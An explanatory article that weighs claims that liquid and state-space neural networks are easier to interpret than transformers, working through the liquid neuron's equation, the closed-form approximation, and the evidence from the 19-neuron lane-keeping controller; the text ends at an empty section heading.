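# Are liquid and state-space networks easier to interpret than transformers?

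## What was claimed, and about which networks

Liquid neural networks are small recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a fixed-size memory forward. Each neuron follows a differential equation, a rule for how fast a quantity changes, and the neuron's reaction speed depends on the input. Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Daniela Rus, Radu Grosu and their colleagues developed the idea at TU Wien in Vienna, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (IST Austria) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They were inspired by the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. In 2023 Hasani, Lechner, Rus and Alexander Amini launched a company, Liquid AI, to build general-purpose AI models.

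The developers have long claimed that people can understand these networks better than other neural networks. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can find out why a network produces its outputs. Neural networks tend to lack it because nobody writes their rules. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, but doesn't label what each number does. Critics call such networks black boxes, and the standard example is the transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots.

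Hasani called the liquid network "more interpretable" in MIT News' *"Liquid" machine-learning system adapts to changing conditions* (January 2021). Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called liquid networks "compact, interpretable and causal" in a talk that Forbes covered and MIT News excerpted. Liquid AI (2023) extended the claim to commercial products at its launch in December 2023, promising foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) built on a framework that "leads to causality, interpretability, and efficiency". Stephen Pagliuca, one of the lead investors, said the technology offers explainability, whereas existing models are black boxes.

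### The reasons behind the claim

The claim goes back at least to a forerunner of the liquid network. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner et al., 2018) reported controllers that performed as well as deep networks and had "interpretable dynamics at the cell level". *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani, Amini et al., 2020) described a controller with 19 liquid neurons, trained to steer a car, and claimed it was more interpretable than "orders-of-magnitude larger black-box learning systems". The networks compared differ in both neuron type and size.

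Hasani's 2021 remark accompanied another paper, *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020), which hardly discusses interpretability. The researchers proved that the neurons' activity stays within bounds, measured how complicated the networks' responses can be, and tested the networks on data such as road traffic and room occupancy. In the main comparison, the liquid networks did best on four of seven datasets. None of the main experiments tested whether a person could follow what the network was doing, and the researchers left causality to future work.

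Hasani's argument to MIT News was that he had changed the mathematical form of the neuron and wanted "fewer but richer nodes". Fewer nodes leave less to inspect, but richer nodes may be harder to interpret. The paper's measure of richness is the length of the path that a network's activity traces when the input is a circle, and a neuron with a more convoluted response is not obviously easier to describe.

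Later statements gave other reasons. In MIT News' *These neural networks know what they're doing* (October 2021), Hasani said that because the networks reason causally, "we can know and point out how they function". *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, released by MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department in April 2023, says the networks are interpretable because their parameters can change over time, but doesn't explain why a changing network should be easier to follow. Rus credited the networks' small size, telling VentureBeat that with 19 neurons, her team can extract a decision tree, a branching list of conditions that leads to each steering choice.

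A network with millions of neurons loses any interpretability that comes from having only 19, but it might keep any that comes from the neuron's equation, provided it still uses that equation.

### What would count as compact, causal or inspectable

Compactness is the easiest part to check because it is a count, but the result depends on what is counted. The 19 neurons only do the steering, and a separate network processes the images first. In IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), Lechner said the whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. VentureBeat reported that a conventional lane-keeping network has about 100,000 neurons and half a million parameters. If the two systems are comparable, the conventional one has more than 5,000 times as many neurons and about seven times as many parameters. Lechner instead compared the liquid system with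 driving models that have many millions of parameters, which makes the gap in parameters about a hundredfold.

A fair test would compare whole systems at equal performance and include other kinds of small networks, because there are other ways to get a small controller. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), a later paper from the same group, lists two: training a conventional recurrent network with few units, or pruning a large network, which can remove 95% of its parameters.

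The developers use "causal" in at least two senses. The first describes the form of the equation. Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argued in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* that the liquid neuron has the form of a dynamic causal model, a tool from brain research with explicit terms for outside influences and for how inputs alter the coupling between parts. A mathematician can check that on paper. The second sense describes what a trained network has learned from its data, such as whether a drone flies towards a red cube because of the cube or because of a bush that happened to stand near it in training. Testing that requires experiments that change the scene and record what the drone does.

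In *Community Perspective*, an interview published by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, Rus says that her group can prove its networks are causal, and that this is why a drone trained in the woods can fly in a city. The funder's own summary of her project, in *Fellows Community*, is more tentative, listing "causal" and "understandable" among the qualities the models will have "if successful". Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London, called the drones' performance remarkable in the April 2023 release, but he made his wider conclusion conditional on other experiments confirming it.

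Hasani's inference that a causal network is interpretable also may not hold, because a network could respond to exactly the right features of a scene through a computation that no one can follow.

Inspectability matters most here, and a useful standard for it is that a person can state what a component does, and that the statement correctly predicts what happens when someone alters the component. Having few parts is not enough. For Rus's decision tree, meeting this standard would mean checking that the tree reproduces the network's choices on new roads. It would also mean trying the same extraction on a conventional network of the same size, to tell whether the liquid neuron contributed anything. The group came to doubt that small size was enough. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* starts from the hypothesis that better interpretability requires single neurons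 that each represent a recognisable strategy.

### How each kind of network carries information

The comparison with transformers depends on how a network gets information from early in a sequence to where it is needed. Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer stores a record for every token so far. At each layer, and for each position in the text, an operation called attention computes how relevant the earlier records are and mixes their contents, weighted by relevance. The store grows with the text, so nothing has to be thrown away. A researcher can print out the weights to see which earlier positions fed into the current one, but can't tell from them what later layers did with the information.

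(Papers and press releases on liquid networks use "attention" differently. They mean the parts of a camera image that most affect the output, which has nothing to do with the transformer's operation.)

A classical recurrent network has a hidden state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. At every step, it computes a new state from the old one and the latest input. It keeps no record of individual steps, so any information it uses later must be stored in the hidden state, mixed with everything else. The best-known design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds learned gates that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new input to let in.

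Liquid networks are recurrent too, but their hidden state evolves in continuous time. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey of such models, a liquid neuron responds quickly when its input requires a change and integrates slowly while conditions are stable. Rus gave Quanta Magazine (2023) the example of a driving network that samples the camera more often when the road is twisty. MIT News described this as learning on the job, which is misleading because the weights stay fixed after training while the reaction speed varies.

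The family has three main members, of which the liquid time-constant network (LTC) is the original. The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) replaces the slow step-by-step solution of the equation with an approximate formula. Rus called the CfC "causal, compact, explainable" in a November 2022 MIT EECS release, *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models*. A neural circuit policy (NCP) is a controller with a few sparsely connected liquid neurons, in a layout inspired by the worm's. Most of the evidence for interpretability comes from NCPs.

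State-space models also carry a hidden state of fixed size, but they update it linearly, so the new state is a weighted sum of the old state and the new input. A computer can regroup a long chain of these sums and work on many steps at once, which makes training on large amounts of text practical. The linear form also makes the state a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, which researchers can trace. In Mamba, a family of state-space language models, the weights in the sum depend on the current token, so a layer can keep one word's contribution and let another's fade. A liquid neuron's reaction speed also depends on the input, but it depends on the hidden state too, so the neuron's update is not linear.

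These descriptions alone suggest that recurrent networks of every kind might be harder to interpret than transformers, because they blend the past into one state while a transformer keeps it in separate records. The developers' claim contradicts this, so it must depend on something other than how liquid networks store information.

### Open weights, explanations and mechanisms

"Transparent", like "causal", is used in more than one sense. Sometimes it means that a company has published its model. When Liquid AI (2025) released LFM2, the second generation of its Liquid Foundation Models (LFMs), it spoke of introducing the architecture "in full transparency to the world", and anyone could download the weights. Outsiders need the weights to run experiments, but having them is not enough to understand what they do. In *Liquid Foundation Models*, the September 2024 announcement of the first generation,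 the company wrote that it could analyse the models with classical signal-processing methods and probe them "from model outputs to model internals", but it declined to release them, so outsiders could not check these claims.

In other cases transparency means an explanation of one output. Vorbach and colleagues used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and found that the NCP's map centred on the red cube while the maps of rival networks did not. These maps don't show how the network turns the influential pixels into a steering command, and a good map for one frame doesn't guarantee a good map for the next. The team had made a similar observation with the 2020 car, whose maps highlighted the horizon and the edges of the road. "That was a cool observation, but we didn't quantify it," Hasani said in October 2021.

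The most demanding sense of interpretability requires an account of the mechanism, explaining which components compute what and how their results combine into the output. Hasani claimed this too, saying in IST Austria's 2020 release that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". He added that "Achieving this degree of interpretability is impossible for larger deep learning models." He meant this as a point in favour of his own network, but the obstacle he named was size, which also applies to large liquid networks. Rus described the same limit when she told VentureBeat about the decision tree: "We cannot do that for 100,000 or more."

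In January 2021 Hasani still wanted to "scale down". By November 2022 he was recommending the CfC as a way to build larger networks, and the first Liquid Foundation Models had between 1.3 billion and 40.3 billion parameters. The smallest was about 17,000 times the size of the entire driving system. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes the current generation as combining attention with short convolutions, which are layers that mix neighbouring tokens. Hasani's reasons for recommending the company's models have also changed. In McKinsey's *The case for liquid foundation models*, an undated interview, he cites cost, speed, control and reliability, and interpretability does not come up.

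"Impossible" may be too strong. It fits inspecting a network neuron by neuron, but few people who study large language models work that way. Most look for patterns of activity spread over many neurons, or for groups of components that carry out one computation together, and test their findings by intervening in the model. Those methods were developed around transformers, and experiments on a 19-neuron controller cannot settle how well they work on other architectures.

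## How a liquid neuron works

Hasani's node is "richer" because it has its own differential equation, which Hasani and colleagues based loosely on models of nerve cells in small animals. In *Intelligence on the Edge*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hasani said the team chose the worm because its neurons don't fire in all-or-nothing spikes. Their activity rises and falls smoothly, so the team could train an artificial version with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

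### The equation

Each liquid neuron holds one number, its activity x. With no input, the activity leaks away at a rate set by the neuron's time constant, τ (tau). After τ seconds, about 37% is left. In symbols, dx/dt = −x/τ, where dx/dt is how fast x is changing.

A synapse, which is a connection from an input or another neuron, adds a current equal to f(A − x). It pulls the neuron's activity, x, towards the value A, which neuroscientists call the reversal potential. The factor f is the synapse's strength at a given moment. A small function with trained weights, θ, computes f from the network's inputs at that moment, I, and the activity of the connected neurons. The pull weakens as x approaches A and reverses if x goes past A.

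Adding the leak and the current gives dx/dt = −x/τ + f(A − x). Collecting the terms that contain x gives the usual form of the LTC equation:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

In any equation of the form dx/dt = −ax + b, with a and b constant, x moves towards b/a and closes about 63% of the remaining gap every 1/a seconds. Here a is 1/τ + f and b is fA. So as long as f holds steady, the neuron has

effective time constant = 1/(1/τ + f) = τ/(1 + τf)

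resting value = fA/(1/τ + f) = τfA/(1 + τf)

An older design, the continuous-time recurrent network, uses dx/dt = −x/τ + f. There the input pushes the activity up or down, but the time constant is always τ. In the liquid neuron f also multiplies x, so the input changes the speed too. (The same product of input and state is why the developers compare the equation to a causal model.)

### One neuron with numbers

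Take a neuron with one synapse and a τ of 1 second.

| f (per second) | Effective time constant | Resting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 second | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 seconds | 0.5A |
| 4 | 0.2 seconds | 0.8A |

Suppose that A is 1, the neuron's activity starts at 0, and a strong input makes f jump to 4. The activity reaches 0.51 after 0.2 seconds and 0.76 after 0.6 seconds. If f then drops back to 0, the activity falls much more slowly than it rose, losing 18% in the next 0.2 seconds.

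In a working network f changes all the time, so the activity follows a moving target at a varying speed.

### What a person can read off

At any moment, a liquid neuron's activity and current speed are easy to read, as is whether each synapse is pushing the activity up or down.

The speed can add information that the activity lacks. If the example neuron has two synapses, one with A = 1 and one with A = −1, and f is 4 for both, the pulls cancel and the neuron rests at 0, as it would with no input. Its activity doesn't show whether it is idle or held in place by two strong inputs, but its time constant does, because it is 0.11 seconds with the inputs and 1 second without them.

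A synapse pushes a neuron's activity up if A is above the current activity and down if A is below it. If every A is either 1 or −1, and the neuron's activity starts between those values, each synapse always pushes in the same direction, so a person can label it as excitatory or inhibitory. If the A values vary more, the direction can change. For example, a synapse with A = 0.5 pushes the activity up from 0.2 but down from 0.7.

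*Continuous-Time Machine Learning* argues that an explicit time constant separates a network's memory from the rest of its computation, which makes the network more interpretable and lets engineers control the two independently. This is only partly true of the liquid neuron, because the same f appears in both halves of its equation. With a single synapse, the resting value is always A times (1 − effective time constant/τ), so the effective time constant determines the resting value. The two can vary separately only if the neuron has several synapses.

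LSTM cells also have a variable time constant, so their speed can be read in the same way as a liquid neuron's. The same survey shows that the forget gate sets this constant, which equals the time step divided by (1 − gate). With steps of 0.1 seconds, a gate of 0.9 gives 1 second and a gate of 0.5 gives 0.2 seconds, the same range as in the table.

Explaining why a neuron has a particular speed is harder. The speed depends on f, which depends on other neurons, and their activity may depend in turn on the first neuron. *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) reports 253 synapses in the 19-neuron driving controller. The paper's conversion procedure uses three trained numbers for each synapse: its A and two numbers that shape f. That makes more than 750 numbers, which would fit on a page but are too many to follow in one's head, and none has a label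 such as "left-hand bend".

### What the theorems guarantee

If a neuron's speed depends on its input, its speed and activity could in principle grow without limit. Hasani and colleagues proved that both are bounded, assuming that the synapse's response is a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1) multiplied by a positive weight W. The f in the worked example can reach 4 because it includes this weight.

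The time constant then always lies between τ/(1 + τW) and τ. For τ = 1 second and W = 4, it lies between 0.2 and 1 second, so the first and last rows of the table are the extremes.

The neuron's activity also stays between the lowest and highest A among its synapses, with the range widened to include 0 if necessary, provided it starts there. This holds however large the input becomes. At the top of the range, the leak can only lower the activity or leave it unchanged, and no synapse can raise it because no A is higher. The same reasoning applies at the bottom. This limit is useful in a controller for a car or a drone, where an internal value that grew unchecked could produce an extreme command.

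The guarantees depend on which function the network uses for f, so it helps to check this before relying on the theorems. The paper's algorithm also allows functions such as tanh, which can be negative. If τ is 2 seconds and f is −0.6, then 1/τ + f is −0.1, and the activity keeps moving away from its resting value instead of settling.

Even where they hold, the theorems are little help in judging whether a person can understand the network. A third theorem in the same paper suggests that understanding it may be difficult. For any smooth system that runs without inputs and stays within bounds for a limited time, some LTC network follows its path as closely as one likes. Bounded networks can therefore behave in extremely complicated ways, and they don't have to be big to do so. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* describes work by Beer on ordinary continuous-time networks, which found that just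 two neurons can produce steady states, repeating cycles, or two alternative resting points, depending on the network's parameters.

An engineer can use a neuron's stability to work out how far its activity can go, but not what that activity means. An LSTM's outputs also stay between −1 and 1 by construction, and few people would call it transparent for that reason.

### Removing the solver

The resting-value formula applies only while f is constant. In a real network, f changes with the activity of other neurons, so the equation has no simple exact solution. A computer has to simulate it in small steps, using a program called a numerical solver. Standard solvers need a great many steps for liquid networks because fast and slow changes occur side by side.

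Hasani and colleagues wrote their own solver, which computes each step of length Δt as

new x = (x + Δt·fA) / (1 + Δt(1/τ + f))

For the example neuron with f = 4 and A = 1, one step of 0.1 seconds moves the neuron's state from 0 to 0.27, while the true value is 0.31. Shorter steps are more accurate but take more computing.

The 2022 paper replaced the simulation with a formula that gives the activity after any elapsed time t directly:

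x(t) ≈ (x(0) − A) · e^(−(1/τ + f(I))t) · f(−I) + A

Here f(I) is the synapse's response to the current input and f(−I) is its response to the same input with the sign reversed. The theorem gives an approximation for one neuron with one input and no connection back to itself. MIT's press release described the result more broadly, as a solution to an equation that had gone unsolved since 1907.

The derivation changes the problem in two places. It first removes the neuron's connection to itself, so that f depends only on the input and textbook methods apply. It then adds a term, A/τ, to the equation to get a tidier answer. As *Liquid Gated Attention* (Jiang, Xu and Yang, 2026) sets out, the neuron then keeps a fraction g of its old activity over each interval and takes the remaining 1 − g from A. With τ = 1 second and f = 4, g is 0.37 after 0.2 seconds, so the time constant is still 0.2 seconds.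 But the resting value is now A instead of 0.8A, and it is A even when f is 0. The input still affects how fast the neuron approaches its resting value, but no longer affects the value itself. Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term may seem to alter the behaviour profoundly, but say it made little difference in their numerical experiments.

The other change is that the formula uses only the latest input, with f(−I) as a correction, whereas the exact solution of the altered equation needs the sum of f over the whole interval. The researchers proved that the resulting error is at most the starting distance from A multiplied by e^(−t/τ), and that some inputs come arbitrarily close to this limit. For τ = 1 second, the worst case is 5% of the starting distance after 3 seconds but 90% after a tenth of a second. The proof therefore guarantees little accuracy over short intervals,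 and it bounds the error relative to the altered equation, not the original one.

The practical test was more encouraging. The researchers took recordings from the 19-neuron controller driving a real car, put its trained parameters into the formula, and compared the output neuron's activity with the original. The mean squared error was 0.006, or a typical gap of about 0.08. This is good evidence that the approximation works for that controller, but the MIT EECS release said the formula would reproduce "the exact behavior", which an approximation can't do. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, Cantini and colleagues have since found an exact closed form, which a computer evaluates recursively to any chosen precision.

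### Whether the time constant survives

In the formula above, the time constant is still easy to find because 1/τ + f appears in the exponent. But the network most people call a CfC departs further from the original liquid neuron.

The exponential made training difficult because it shrinks so fast that the learning signal fades with it. So Hasani and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid, σ, which falls more gently. They also replaced the fixed value A with a trained network, h, and the starting term with another, g (unrelated to the fraction above). The result is

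x(t) = σ(−f·t) · g + (1 − σ(−f·t)) · h

The neuron's state is now a blend of two values, g and h, both computed from the current input and the previous state. When f is positive, the blend still shifts from g to h over time, and a larger f makes it shift faster, so a person can still read f as a speed. But f is no longer strictly a time constant, because a sigmoid doesn't close the same share of the gap in each equal stretch of time. The neuron also no longer has the fixed A, which showed where a synapse was pulling the state, so a person has to understand what g and h compute to know where the state is heading.

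When the data come in regular steps and the model doesn't use elapsed time, even the speed is no longer meaningful. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) uses CfCs this way and states that f can then no longer be interpreted as the time constant of a continuous system. It treats f as an adaptive gate, which is how the corresponding part of an LSTM is usually described.

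Giving up the readable form sometimes improves performance, but not always. In one experiment, networks learned to predict the movements of a simulated walking robot. The original LTC had an error of 0.662 and took 0.78 minutes for each pass through the training data. The CfC was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.643, and about ten times as fast, at 0.08 minutes. A version that stayed closer to the derived formula was nearly as fast, at 0.12 minutes, but its error was 0.948. On a different task, recognising human activities from phone sensors, this simpler version was the most accurate of all.

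The 2022 paper recommends CfCs when interpretability matters, but it cites Hasani's 2020 dissertation, which is older than the CfC. The paper also speculates that causes may be easier to infer from the differential-equation version. Even without a solver, the computer must still process a sequence in order, which Hasani named in 2026 as the obstacle to scaling CfCs up.

### Adapting without learning

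The variable speed has led to a common misunderstanding that liquid networks learn on the job. MIT News used that phrase in January 2021, and The Next Web used it the next day in the headline *MIT's new 'liquid' neural network learns on the job* (2021). MIT's November 2022 release used it again and described the networks as adaptable after training, "while many traditional models are fixed".

Hasani corrected this in the July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He defined continual learning as a system retuning its own parameters as it keeps receiving new data. Liquid networks don't do this, because only their dynamics respond to the input.

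Training sets τ, A and the weights θ inside f, and nothing changes them afterwards. Only the value of f varies, and with it the effective time constant. It is easy to think that the parameters themselves keep changing, since Rus told Quanta Magazine that the networks can "change their underlying equations", and an MIT News caption said that the network varies its equations' parameters. MIT's 2023 drone release repeats this mistake in claiming that changing parameters make the networks interpretable.

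Hasani's example was a self-driving car caught in sudden rain. Drops on the camera add noise, although the road is the same. A slow neuron smooths out brief disturbances. If something shifts its target for 0.05 seconds, a neuron with a time constant of 1 second moves only 5% of the way to the new target, while one with a time constant of 0.2 seconds moves 22%. But if the drops themselves raise f, the neuron speeds up and lets more of the noise through. So whether a liquid network ignores rain depends on what its synapses learned to respond to, not just on the equation.

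Replaying a video would show how adapting differs from learning. If an engineer resets the neurons to their starting activity and replays the same video, a liquid network gives the same steering commands as before, however many hours it has driven in between. A network that had kept learning might give different ones. This makes inspection easier because a correct description of the trained liquid network stays correct. But a single camera frame is not enough to predict the steering, because the response also depends on the activity left over from earlier frames.

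## What was inspected in the 19-neuron driving controller

The developers' most detailed attempt to describe a trained liquid network was for their 2020 lane-keeping system, which steered a Toyota Prius using a camera. Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), explains how the researchers built the system, tested it on the road and examined its neurons.

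### From camera to steering

The system has two parts, trained together to imitate a human driver. The first is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to pick out local patterns. It reduces each camera frame (200 by 78 pixels in three colours, or 46,800 numbers) to 32 numbers, called features.

The second part is the neural circuit policy (NCP). Its 32 sensory neurons pass the features to 12 interneurons, which send signals to six command neurons, and these control one motor neuron. The count of 19 excludes the sensory neurons. Signals run forwards from layer to layer, except that the command neurons also connect to one another. The motor neuron's activity gives the curvature of the path the car should follow, and a formula turns this into a steering-wheel angle. The network doesn't control the car's speed.

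A program wires the network by linking each neuron to randomly chosen neurons in the next layer and randomly making each synapse excitatory or inhibitory. The four-layer layout comes from the worm, but nobody assigns functions to the 19 neurons in advance, so a person has to work them out after training. For an earlier parking controller in the same thesis, the researchers built 39 neurons into pathways with chosen functions, so Hasani could say what every neuron was for.

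The driving controller takes in 30 frames a second and computes six small time steps for each frame. Both rates are fixed, so Rus's example of a network that samples the camera more often on a twisty road doesn't apply to this controller.

### What "19 neurons" leaves out

The researchers built three other systems to compare with the NCP system. One replaces the NCP with an LSTM, and another replaces it with a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), whose neurons have fixed time constants. Both use the same image network design as the NCP system. The third is a purely convolutional network (CNN) that steers using only the current frame. The table shows the total parameter count for each system, summed from the counts Hasani gives for its parts.

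| System | Neurons in controller | Synapses in controller | Parameters in controller | Parameters in whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 19 | 253 | 1,065 | 80,485 |
| CT-RNN | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 | 85,693 |
| LSTM | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 | 104,317 |
| CNN | no separate controller | – | – | 5,068,900 |

The NCP accounts for only 1.3% of its own system's parameters. The image network has the other 79,420. (The total is slightly higher than the 75,000 that Lechner gave later in 2020.)

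The CNN is 63 times the size of the NCP system, but little of that gap comes from the liquid neurons. The layer sizes in the thesis imply that about 96% of the CNN's parameters are in a single layer, which connects 4,864 image features to 1,000 units. None of the recurrent systems has this layer, because each works from a 32-feature summary. This is also why the CNN is 49 times the size of the LSTM system. Switching from the LSTM to the NCP shrinks the whole system by less than a quarter.

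The controllers differ much more. The LSTM has 97 times as many synapses as the NCP, and the CT-RNN has 24 times as many. Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives With Just a Few Neurons* gives these ratios as 970 and 241, about ten times too high. The LSTM controller has only 23 times as many parameters as the NCP, because each liquid synapse has several trained parameters.

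The 32 features are a bigger obstacle to understanding the steering than any of these ratios. The thesis doesn't identify what any of the features represents, so even a complete account of the 19 neurons would start from 32 unexplained numbers. It's also unclear how much of the steering the neurons compute. One of the features might already encode how sharply the road bends, in which case the NCP would mainly smooth a steering signal computed by the image network.

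### Recorded roads and real ones

The researchers first compared the networks on about five hours of driving recorded around Boston in dry, wet and snowy weather. They cut out lane changes, crossings and congestion, split the rest into ten parts, and tested each network on the part it hadn't seen in training. The table gives the average squared error, with the standard deviation across the ten parts.

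| Network | Error on unseen recordings |
|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 units | 3.17 ± 3.85 |
| NCP, 19 neurons | 3.22 ± 3.92 |
| LSTM, 19 units | 3.38 ± 4.48 |
| CT-RNN, 64 units | 3.43 ± 4.55 |
| CNN | 4.28 ± 4.63 |
| Liquid neurons, fully connected | 5.18 ± 4.19 |
| Liquid neurons, randomly wired | 5.19 ± 5.43 |

The LSTM did best, but its lead over the NCP is tiny compared with the variation between parts. The worm-inspired layout seems to have helped, since liquid neurons wired in other ways (the last two rows) had larger errors than the CNN. An LSTM with only 19 units came close to the NCP. The experiment didn't include a transformer, so it offers no direct evidence on whether liquid networks are easier to understand than transformers.

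For the road tests, the researchers trained new networks on 94 minutes of driving on a private track through a forest. The LSTM again had the lowest error on the held-out validation recordings, at 3.70, followed by the CT-RNN at 4.62, the NCP at 5.09 and the CNN at 6.44. Each network then steered the real car at a constant 4.47 metres per second (about 16 km/h) for five laps with a clean image and two laps at each of three levels of added noise. The researchers counted a crash whenever the car left the road and a person had to steer it back.

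The noise was severe. At the highest level, the researchers added a random number with a standard deviation of 0.55 to every pixel value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Hasani reports that the NCP stayed on the road much better than its rivals as the noise increased. In two incidents at the highest level, the LSTM and the CNN drove off the road at places where the NCP and the CT-RNN did not. The networks that left the road included the one with the lowest error on both sets of recordings.

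Recordings are a poor guide partly because a wrong command has no consequences in them. On the road, it changes the next camera images, and errors can build up. Hasani also suspects that LSTMs learn misleading long-term patterns, whereas a driver keeping to a lane doesn't need to remember images from more than a few seconds ago. This is plausible, but the road test can't confirm it because the systems differed in more than their controllers.

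The researchers trained the NCP's image network at a learning rate of 0.000025, compared with 0.0005 for the rival systems. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, so the NCP's image network changed in steps one-twentieth the size. The researchers also road-tested only one trained network of each type, and a network from a second training run might have driven differently. A cleaner experiment would freeze one image network, attach each type of controller to it, and repeat the training several times.

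The case for interpretability includes robustness to noise partly because of how Hasani defines interpretability. He first writes that one model is more interpretable than another if people can better comprehend its internal dynamics and decisions, then widens the term to cover causality, fairness, robustness, reliability, usability and trust. Staying on the road in heavy noise counts as evidence of interpretability only under the wider definition, because a car can do so for reasons nobody understands.

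### Saliency maps of the road

The most widely reproduced evidence is a set of saliency maps of the camera image, made with a method called VisualBackProp. At each layer of the convolutional network, the method averages the activity of all the filters to get one coarse picture of where the layer responded. It enlarges the last layer's picture to match the one before, multiplies the two point by point, and repeats this with the result until it reaches the first layer. A patch of road ends up bright only if every layer responded to it.

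The bright areas in the NCP's maps lay mostly on the road's horizon. The LSTM's maps usually highlighted the roadsides but changed with the lighting. The CT-RNN's maps were inconsistent, and the CNN's highlighted the roadsides but not the road itself. Hasani had argued beforehand that a lane-keeping system should look to the horizon, and he took the maps as evidence that only the NCP had learned the right causal structure. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), he called the NCP's focus on the kerbside and the horizon "unique among artificial intelligence systems". But the thesis reports that the LSTM and the CNN also focused on the roadside, so at most the focus on the horizon was unique, and only among the four networks compared.

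The maps show very little about the liquid neurons, because VisualBackProp uses only the activity of the convolutional layers. Replacing all 1,065 of the NCP's parameters with random numbers would make the steering useless but leave the map for any given frame unchanged. Hasani says he limited the analysis to the convolutional layers, which all the systems shared, to see how they had developed differently in each system.

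The liquid neurons could still have affected the maps indirectly. During training, the error signal passes back through the controller to the image network, so the choice of controller may change what the image network responds to. But the different learning rates could also have produced different maps.

The maps also don't establish that the horizon affected the steering, because an image network can respond strongly to something that has no effect on the controller's output. A researcher could test this by blurring only the horizon and measuring how much the steering command changes, then doing the same with a patch of the same size elsewhere in the frame.

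The researchers measured how stable the maps were. For 200 frames, they compared the map of the clean image with the map of the noisy one, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 when two images are identical. The NCP system's maps changed least. This is evidence that noise disrupted its image processing less, which fits the road results. But the index doesn't measure whether a map is right, since a network whose maps always highlighted the same irrelevant tree would also score well.

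### The 2018 worm circuits

To support their claims about individual neurons, the researchers needed a way to look inside the controller. They had tried this two years earlier on a smaller network, based on the circuit that makes the worm *C. elegans* move forwards or backwards when someone taps its dish. Biologists have mapped this circuit, and Lechner and his co-authors kept its wiring but used random search to find new settings for its neurons and synapses, so that it could balance a pole or park a small robot.

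In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) used a version with 11 neurons and 28 synapses and introduced a procedure for working out what each neuron contributes. The procedure compares how the recorded activity of two neurons changes at each time step. A step counts as positive if both rise or both fall, and as negative if one rises while the other falls. A neuron with mostly positive steps is a positive contributor to the other neuron, one with mostly negative steps is an antagonist, and one with a more even mixture switches between the two roles.

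(The printed rule can't be quite what the researchers used. It classes a neuron as positive if its positive steps exceed half the number of its negative ones, and as negative in the reverse case. A neuron with 40 positive and 60 negative steps would be both, and no neuron with any steps to count could ever land in the mixed group.)

For the motor neuron that turned the parking robot right, the procedure found three positive contributors, three antagonists and at least two neurons that switched. One of the positive contributors was AVA, a command neuron that was highly active during right turns. AVA's time constant was also one of the two that varied most, which the researchers linked to its role in switching between manoeuvres.

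The procedure measures correlation, despite the word "contributor". Two neurons' activity may rise together because one excites the other, because the same sensor excites both, or because the robot's movement changes what both receive. There is separate evidence that AVA plays a causal role, since the researchers had assigned the motor neurons it controls to turning right and moving forwards. That evidence comes from the wiring, so it was available before the robot moved.

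The procedure needs only recordings of activity, so it would work just as well on other recurrent networks. Hasani and colleagues trained an LSTM with as many cells as the worm circuit has neurons, but they used it to compare performance and didn't report whether its cells were harder to classify. The worm circuit averaged 2,587 to the LSTM's 1,589 on a simulated running robot, but scored 91.5 to the LSTM's 97.5 on driving a weak car up a steep hill.

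### Activity and speed, neuron by neuron

The researchers recorded the activity of every neuron in the driving controller while the car drove round the track. For each neuron, they drew the car's route and coloured each point by the neuron's activity there. A second set of maps showed each neuron's effective time constant, which Hasani calls its coupling sensitivity.

Hasani describes five neurons. One interneuron became active and reacted faster in left turns. Another became active in right turns. One command neuron was active and reacted quickly on straight stretches, and switched off in left turns. A second command neuron stayed at low activity and handled small corrections on straights. The motor neuron's activity followed the main manoeuvres, while its reaction speed stayed fairly constant on straights and gave smoother responses in bends.

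These findings are specific, and the speed maps add information that activity alone does not provide. The motor neuron and the first interneuron adjusted their speeds in opposite ways in left turns, so the controller does not speed up or slow down as a whole in a bend. The thesis includes both kinds of map for all the neurons, and Hasani writes that a person can interpret every neuron as immediately as the five he describes. He concludes that this opens the black box of neural networks for the first time.

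The maps don't support such a strong conclusion. A neuron that is active in left turns may cause the car to turn left, but it may instead reflect a turn that other neurons have already begun, or respond to something that tends to appear on left bends. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because every test lap ran anticlockwise along the same outer route, so the car turned left more than right, and each bend had the same trees beside it on every lap. Mapping the neuron's activity on another road, or on the same road driven clockwise, would help show whether it responds to left turns or to a particular part of the forest.

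Hasani makes the even stronger claim that people can identify a cell's role "at any driving decision." The maps only show when a neuron tends to be active over a whole lap. Explaining one decision would require working out how much each neuron contributed to that steering command, through synapses whose strength changes from moment to moment.

### Principal components

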